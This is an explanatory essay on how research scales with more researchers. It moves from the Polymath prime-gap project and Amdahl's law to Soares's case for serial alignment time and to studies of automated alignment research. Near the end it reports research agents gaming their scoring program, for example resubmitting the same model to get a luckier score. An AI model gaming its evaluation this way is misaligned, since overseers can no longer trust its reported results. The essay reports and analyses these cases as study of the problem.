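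Zhang had published little in the area for over a decade. Peter Sarnak, a mathematician at the Institute for Advanced Study, said in the institute's *Yitang Zhang's Spectacular Mathematical Journey* that Zhang had worked very stubbornly on the problem for many years and liked to be left alone.

He had made little effort to reduce the number, and other mathematicians soon reduced it. They worked together on blogs and a shared website as a Polymath project, a form of open collaboration that the mathematician Timothy Gowers had pioneered in 2009.

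| Date | Proven gap | Who | How they worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| May 2013 | 70,000,000 | Zhang | Alone, for years |
| July 2013 | 4,680 | The Polymath project | Together, for about two months |
| November 2013 | 600 | James Maynard | Alone, over about a year |
| May 2014 | 246 | The Polymath project, with Maynard | Together, for several months |

The crowd could work quickly because Zhang's proof had separable parts. Quanta Magazine's *Together and Alone, Closing the Prime Gap* (2013) compares his method to fishing for primes with a comb with some teeth snapped off. The first part of the proof estimates how evenly the primes are spread. The second uses that estimate to calculate how many teeth a comb needs to guarantee catching two primes infinitely often. The third finds the shortest suitable comb with that many teeth, and its length is the gap.

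*The "bounded gaps between primes" Polymath project* (Polymath, 2014), a retrospective by the participants, describes how five groups formed "a sort of factory production line". When one group improved an estimate of how the primes are spread, the next used it to reduce how many numbers the proof needed in a pattern called an admissible tuple, and another found a narrower tuple of that size. The size fell from 3,500,000 to 632. The final paper was 163 pages long, but no participant had to keep all of it in mind at once during the research.

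Together, the participants also knew more than any one of them. Someone noticed that an earlier paper had already solved one of the optimisation problems, and several participants knew the difficult theorems of Pierre Deligne that Zhang had used, though Tao did not. *Bounded gaps between primes* (2014) suggests that without the project there might have been thousands of papers, each improving the bound in its own way. Sharing results saved much duplicated work, so the project was hybrid search by people rather than parallel sampling.

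By late summer the project had run out of easy improvements. Maynard had just finished his doctorate and was deliberately avoiding what the project was working on. He went back to a 2003 paper that experts had set aside because it contained an error. He had got stuck some months earlier trying to modify the same family of methods, and now he saw how to get past the obstacle. His comb had 105 teeth and a length of 600. The new argument was much simpler, and it also worked for groups of three or more primes. Andrew Granville, his adviser, told Quanta Magazine that people like him could have done it seven years earlier "if we hadn’t been so sure we couldn’t do it".

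This fits the idea that a crowd improves an existing approach while individuals find new ones, with one complication. Tao independently found much the same method at about the same time as Maynard, and he was part of the crowd, since he was leading the project.

Maynard then joined the project's second phase. Running his calculations with faster code on bigger computers cut the gap from 600 to 300, and further work brought it to 246. Maynard had also proved a gap of 12 by assuming an unproven conjecture, and the participants wanted to lower it. To do so, they had to get a measure of their method's efficiency above 2. Over several weeks they raised it from 1.845 to 1.937 and then to 1.951. A new trick finally took it to 2.018, which lowered the gap to 8, though only by assuming a stronger conjecture. Having a clear score had helped many people make small improvements, but they couldn't work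 out the new trick from it.

Zhang's success is weak evidence about the odds of succeeding as he did, because many mathematicians are making long attempts like his at any time and we hear about the ones who succeed. Tao discourages young mathematicians from spending years alone on a famous problem and says that this has seldom worked well. Large collaborations also fail, and Polymath reports that several other projects stalled after promising starts because nobody could overcome the obstacles that the early ideas ran into.

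The bound of 246 lasted until 2026, when the mathematician Julia Stadlmann lowered it to 240. Three groups then beat her result within days of one another in early September. Song and Yue proved a bound of 236 in *Bounded Gaps Between Primes*, Charton, Hong and colleagues proved 212 in *A New Bound for Small Gaps Between Primes*, and GPT-6 Astra proved 186 in OpenAI's *Improved Short Gaps Between Primes*. Merton would have expected such near-simultaneous results once Stadlmann's work was available. Astra's proof also used the project's 2013 estimates of how the primes are spread, which Maynard's method had seemed to make unnecessary.

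### What a hundred times the researchers would buy

Economists have a formula for how much extra researchers help. In a 1995 model of economic growth, Charles Jones wrote the rate at which new knowledge appears as

dA/dt = δ × L^λ × A^φ

where A is the stock of knowledge, L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant. The exponent φ measures how much earlier discoveries help or hinder later ones. The exponent λ measures how well research divides among people. If λ = 1, twice the researchers make progress twice as fast. If λ is below 1, they partly duplicate one another's work. With λ = 0.5, a hundred times the researchers gives ten times the speed.

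Price's apple example shows where such an exponent could come from. A thousand people pick about 632 different apples, and two thousand pick about 865. Doubling the number of people raises the number of different apples by 37 percent, as λ = 0.45 would predict.

Estimates of λ vary widely. Studies of companies that the economist Samuel Kortum reviewed in 1993 used patents as a crude measure of progress and imply values between 0.1 and 0.6. Tom Davidson's 2023 model of how fast AI might develop used 0.7, and many growth models set λ to 1 for simplicity. λ is hard to estimate more precisely because λ and φ can have similar effects. For example, Bloom, Jones and colleagues calculated in 2020 that keeping up the pace of improvement in computer chips took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. The extra researchers may have got in one another's way, or the remaining ideas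 may have been harder to find.

The formula has no ceiling, however many researchers there are. Amdahl's law, which the computer designer Gene Amdahl proposed for parallel processors in 1967, does have one. If a share s of a job has to happen in order and N workers divide the rest perfectly, the job goes faster by a factor of

1 / (s + (1 − s)/N)

If a fifth of the work must be done one step at a time, adding researchers can't make the whole more than five times faster, because that fifth still takes the same time. The table compares the two formulas.

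| Increase in researchers | Speed-up, λ = 0.25 | Speed-up, λ = 0.5 | Speed-up, λ = 0.75 | Speed-up, Amdahl's law with s = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 1.8 | 3.2 | 5.6 | 3.6 |
| 100 times | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | 4.8 |
| 10,000 times | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 5.0 |

With ten times the researchers, Amdahl's law and λ = 0.5 give nearly the same answer, but with 10,000 times the researchers, their answers differ by a factor of 20. Human research fields rarely grow more than tenfold in a short time, so we can't use their history to determine which formula would apply to a laboratory that suddenly runs 10,000 copies of a model.

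Neither formula covers workers who think faster. A copy that thinks ten times as fast finishes the work ten times as fast, even the steps that must be done in order, unless it has to wait for something else, such as an experiment.

### Soares's serial years

The longest-running argument about this in AI safety concerns *alignment*, the problem of making AI systems reliably pursue the goals that people intend. In 2022, Nate Soares, then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, argued for the importance of serial time in *A note about differential technological development*. He was replying to researchers who justified making AI more capable by saying that their work advanced alignment even more.

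Suppose, he wrote, that alignment takes 1,000 person-years of research. People can do 900 of those in separate five-year pieces. The other 100 consist of four pieces that each take 25 consecutive years, however many people help. If artificial general intelligence (AI that can do nearly all the intellectual work that people can) is 26 years away, that is just enough time. Work that brings it two years closer is then fatal, even if it also completes all 900 of the divisible person-years.

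In this example, four people could work on the long pieces for 25 years while 36 others did the remaining 900 person-years. Adding a forty-first person would not finish the work any sooner. By Amdahl's law, the serial share of 2.5 percent limits the speed-up to a factor of 40.

Soares thought that studying the behaviour of existing AI systems was the easiest part of the research to divide, since many people could do it at once. He thought finding the right concepts was more serial. He doubted that anyone could have produced something like Einstein's general relativity without a few years of working alone, and he thought that fields often need a new generation, raised on the old concepts but able to see past them. He also argued that leading alignment researchers do not "stack", because each new one tends to pursue a new direction. If every direction takes 30 years, adding researchers hardly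 shortens the wait.

Soares's numbers are only an illustration, and his examples all come from theory. One commenter replied that mathematics and theory are almost unique in having to be done serially, whereas engineering work divides well among many people, as rapid technical progress in wartime shows. A defender of Soares answered that people can hand a problem to many engineers only once they know in principle how to solve it, and that alignment had not reached that stage. The case of Zhang and the Polymath project fits this answer quite well, since the project's contributors started work only once Zhang had a proof for them to improve.

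The commenter who contrasted theory with engineering also pointed out that prioritizing serial work makes less sense if nobody knows which work is serial. If that knowledge comes from experiments that many people can run at once, the experiments have to come first. Someone else thought a full theory might not be necessary. Rough alignment methods that worked for today's systems could make those systems useful for aligning slightly better ones, provided the methods stayed ahead of the systems' abilities.

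This last reply has become the main one. Carlsmith (2025) argues in *Can we safely automate alignment research?* that once AI systems can safely do alignment research as well as top human experts, the work will go at least as well as with human labour alone, and much faster. Soares's 25 years were years of human thought, so a model that thinks 50 times as fast would need six months for the same chain, and its copies would not have to wait for a generation to retire. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which took about six weeks, makes it harder to believe that deep theory always takes decades. But that proof started from well-developed mathematics and produced a result that Lean could check, and Soares worries that alignment lacks both.

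### How forecasts count copies

People who forecast automated AI research generally expect progress to grow more slowly than the number of AI copies. In *AI 2027*, a scenario the AI Futures Project published in April 2025, a company runs 200,000 copies of a model, which together equal 50,000 of the best human programmers working at 30 times human speed. The copies make the company's algorithmic progress only four times as fast.

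Duplication alone would not explain a speed-up of only four. If the company had started with 1,000 programmers, then with λ = 0.5 the fiftyfold increase in numbers would give a speed-up of seven, and the extra speed of each copy would raise it to about 200. A speed-up of four is closer to what Amdahl's law predicts if about a quarter of the work gets no faster. In the scenario, the causes are bottlenecks and diminishing returns to coding labour. One obvious bottleneck is the computing time that experiments need, however quickly someone writes their code.

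The group's later model, from December 2025, makes this explicit by combining coding labour with the computing power available for experiments and treating judgement about which experiments to run as a separate multiplier. Adding more copies that only write code therefore helps less and less, while better judgement makes every experiment more useful. The TASTE results on research proposals showed that AI models were still poor at one form of that judgement in 2026.

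*Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) raises a problem that these forecasts mostly leave out. It argues that automated research could convince people that a dangerously misaligned AI is safe, even if none of the research agents is trying to deceive anyone. The agents share weights, training and data, so they tend to make the same mistakes. Someone who counts their findings as independent evidence will be too confident, even if each finding looks reasonable.

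Suppose n copies each estimate how risky a system is, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of r. Averaging their estimates is then as good as averaging

1 / (r + (1 − r)/n)

independent ones. This is Amdahl's law again, with the correlation in place of the serial share. If r = 0.2, a million copies are worth no more than five independent researchers. Human researchers share errors as well, but copies of a single model probably share more of them.

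### Research that comes with a score

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) chose problems where a program could score the results. They took ten common failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to harmful requests, and had AI agents look for ways to train each one out of a small open model. Five agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 worked on each failure at the same time, for up to 48 hours. Each agent would propose a method, train the small model for about 30 minutes, get a score from a separate program, and post the result to a forum that all five could read.

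The score for each test was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

(score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of this share over three to five tests. That mean is zero if any test shows no improvement. Chen and colleagues also rejected methods that damaged the model's general abilities. The best methods closed from 26 percent of the gap (for flattery) to 96 percent (for exploiting flaws in a goal). They also helped on a test that the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

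After 6.4 hours on average, the best methods beat the ideas of 28 experienced safety researchers on all seven failures for which people had proposed something. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison, because each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea but could not test and revise it, whereas the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 scored methods.

The agents got their results from a narrow range of ideas. On flattery, 98 percent of their methods had the small model learn from its own non-flattering answers, and on power-seeking, 95 percent used one family of training methods. Across the ten failures, runs with more varied ideas did no better. Scores kept rising while variety stayed flat or fell slightly, which suggests that much of the gain came from refining earlier methods. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum in a run on flattery, the share of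 the gap that the agents closed fell from 23.3 to 17.1 percent. They made only one run of each kind, so the difference could be luck, but it is consistent with the experiments with agent teams.

An earlier study, Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers*, used a similar arrangement. Nine agents working in parallel worked a total of 800 hours over five days and closed 97 percent of the gap between a weakly trained model and one trained on correct answers. The work cost about $18,000.

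Breadth suits measurable targets because failed attempts waste little time. A bad method uses half an hour of one chip's time, and nobody has to read it. A score also shows the other agents at once which result to build on, as the proven gap did for Polymath. Chen and colleagues put the cost of an agent at about $4 an hour, compared with the $150 an hour they paid people.

The score can also be misleading. Chen and colleagues caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts, and in 26 of those the agent had resubmitted the same model to try for a luckier result. *Automated alignment runs are hard to study* describes three other projects in which the scores often didn't measure what the task was meant to achieve. Each run produced a couple of hundred batches of dense, technical output, and researchers who looked through them often got the wrong impression. If people have to read all the output before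 they can trust it, adding more agents won't speed up the reading.

Chen and colleagues expect slower progress on failures that appear only after an AI has worked for days. If each test took three days, five agents would need 90 days to try 150 methods. A laboratory with 150 chips could test them all in three days, but then none of the methods could be based on results from the others.
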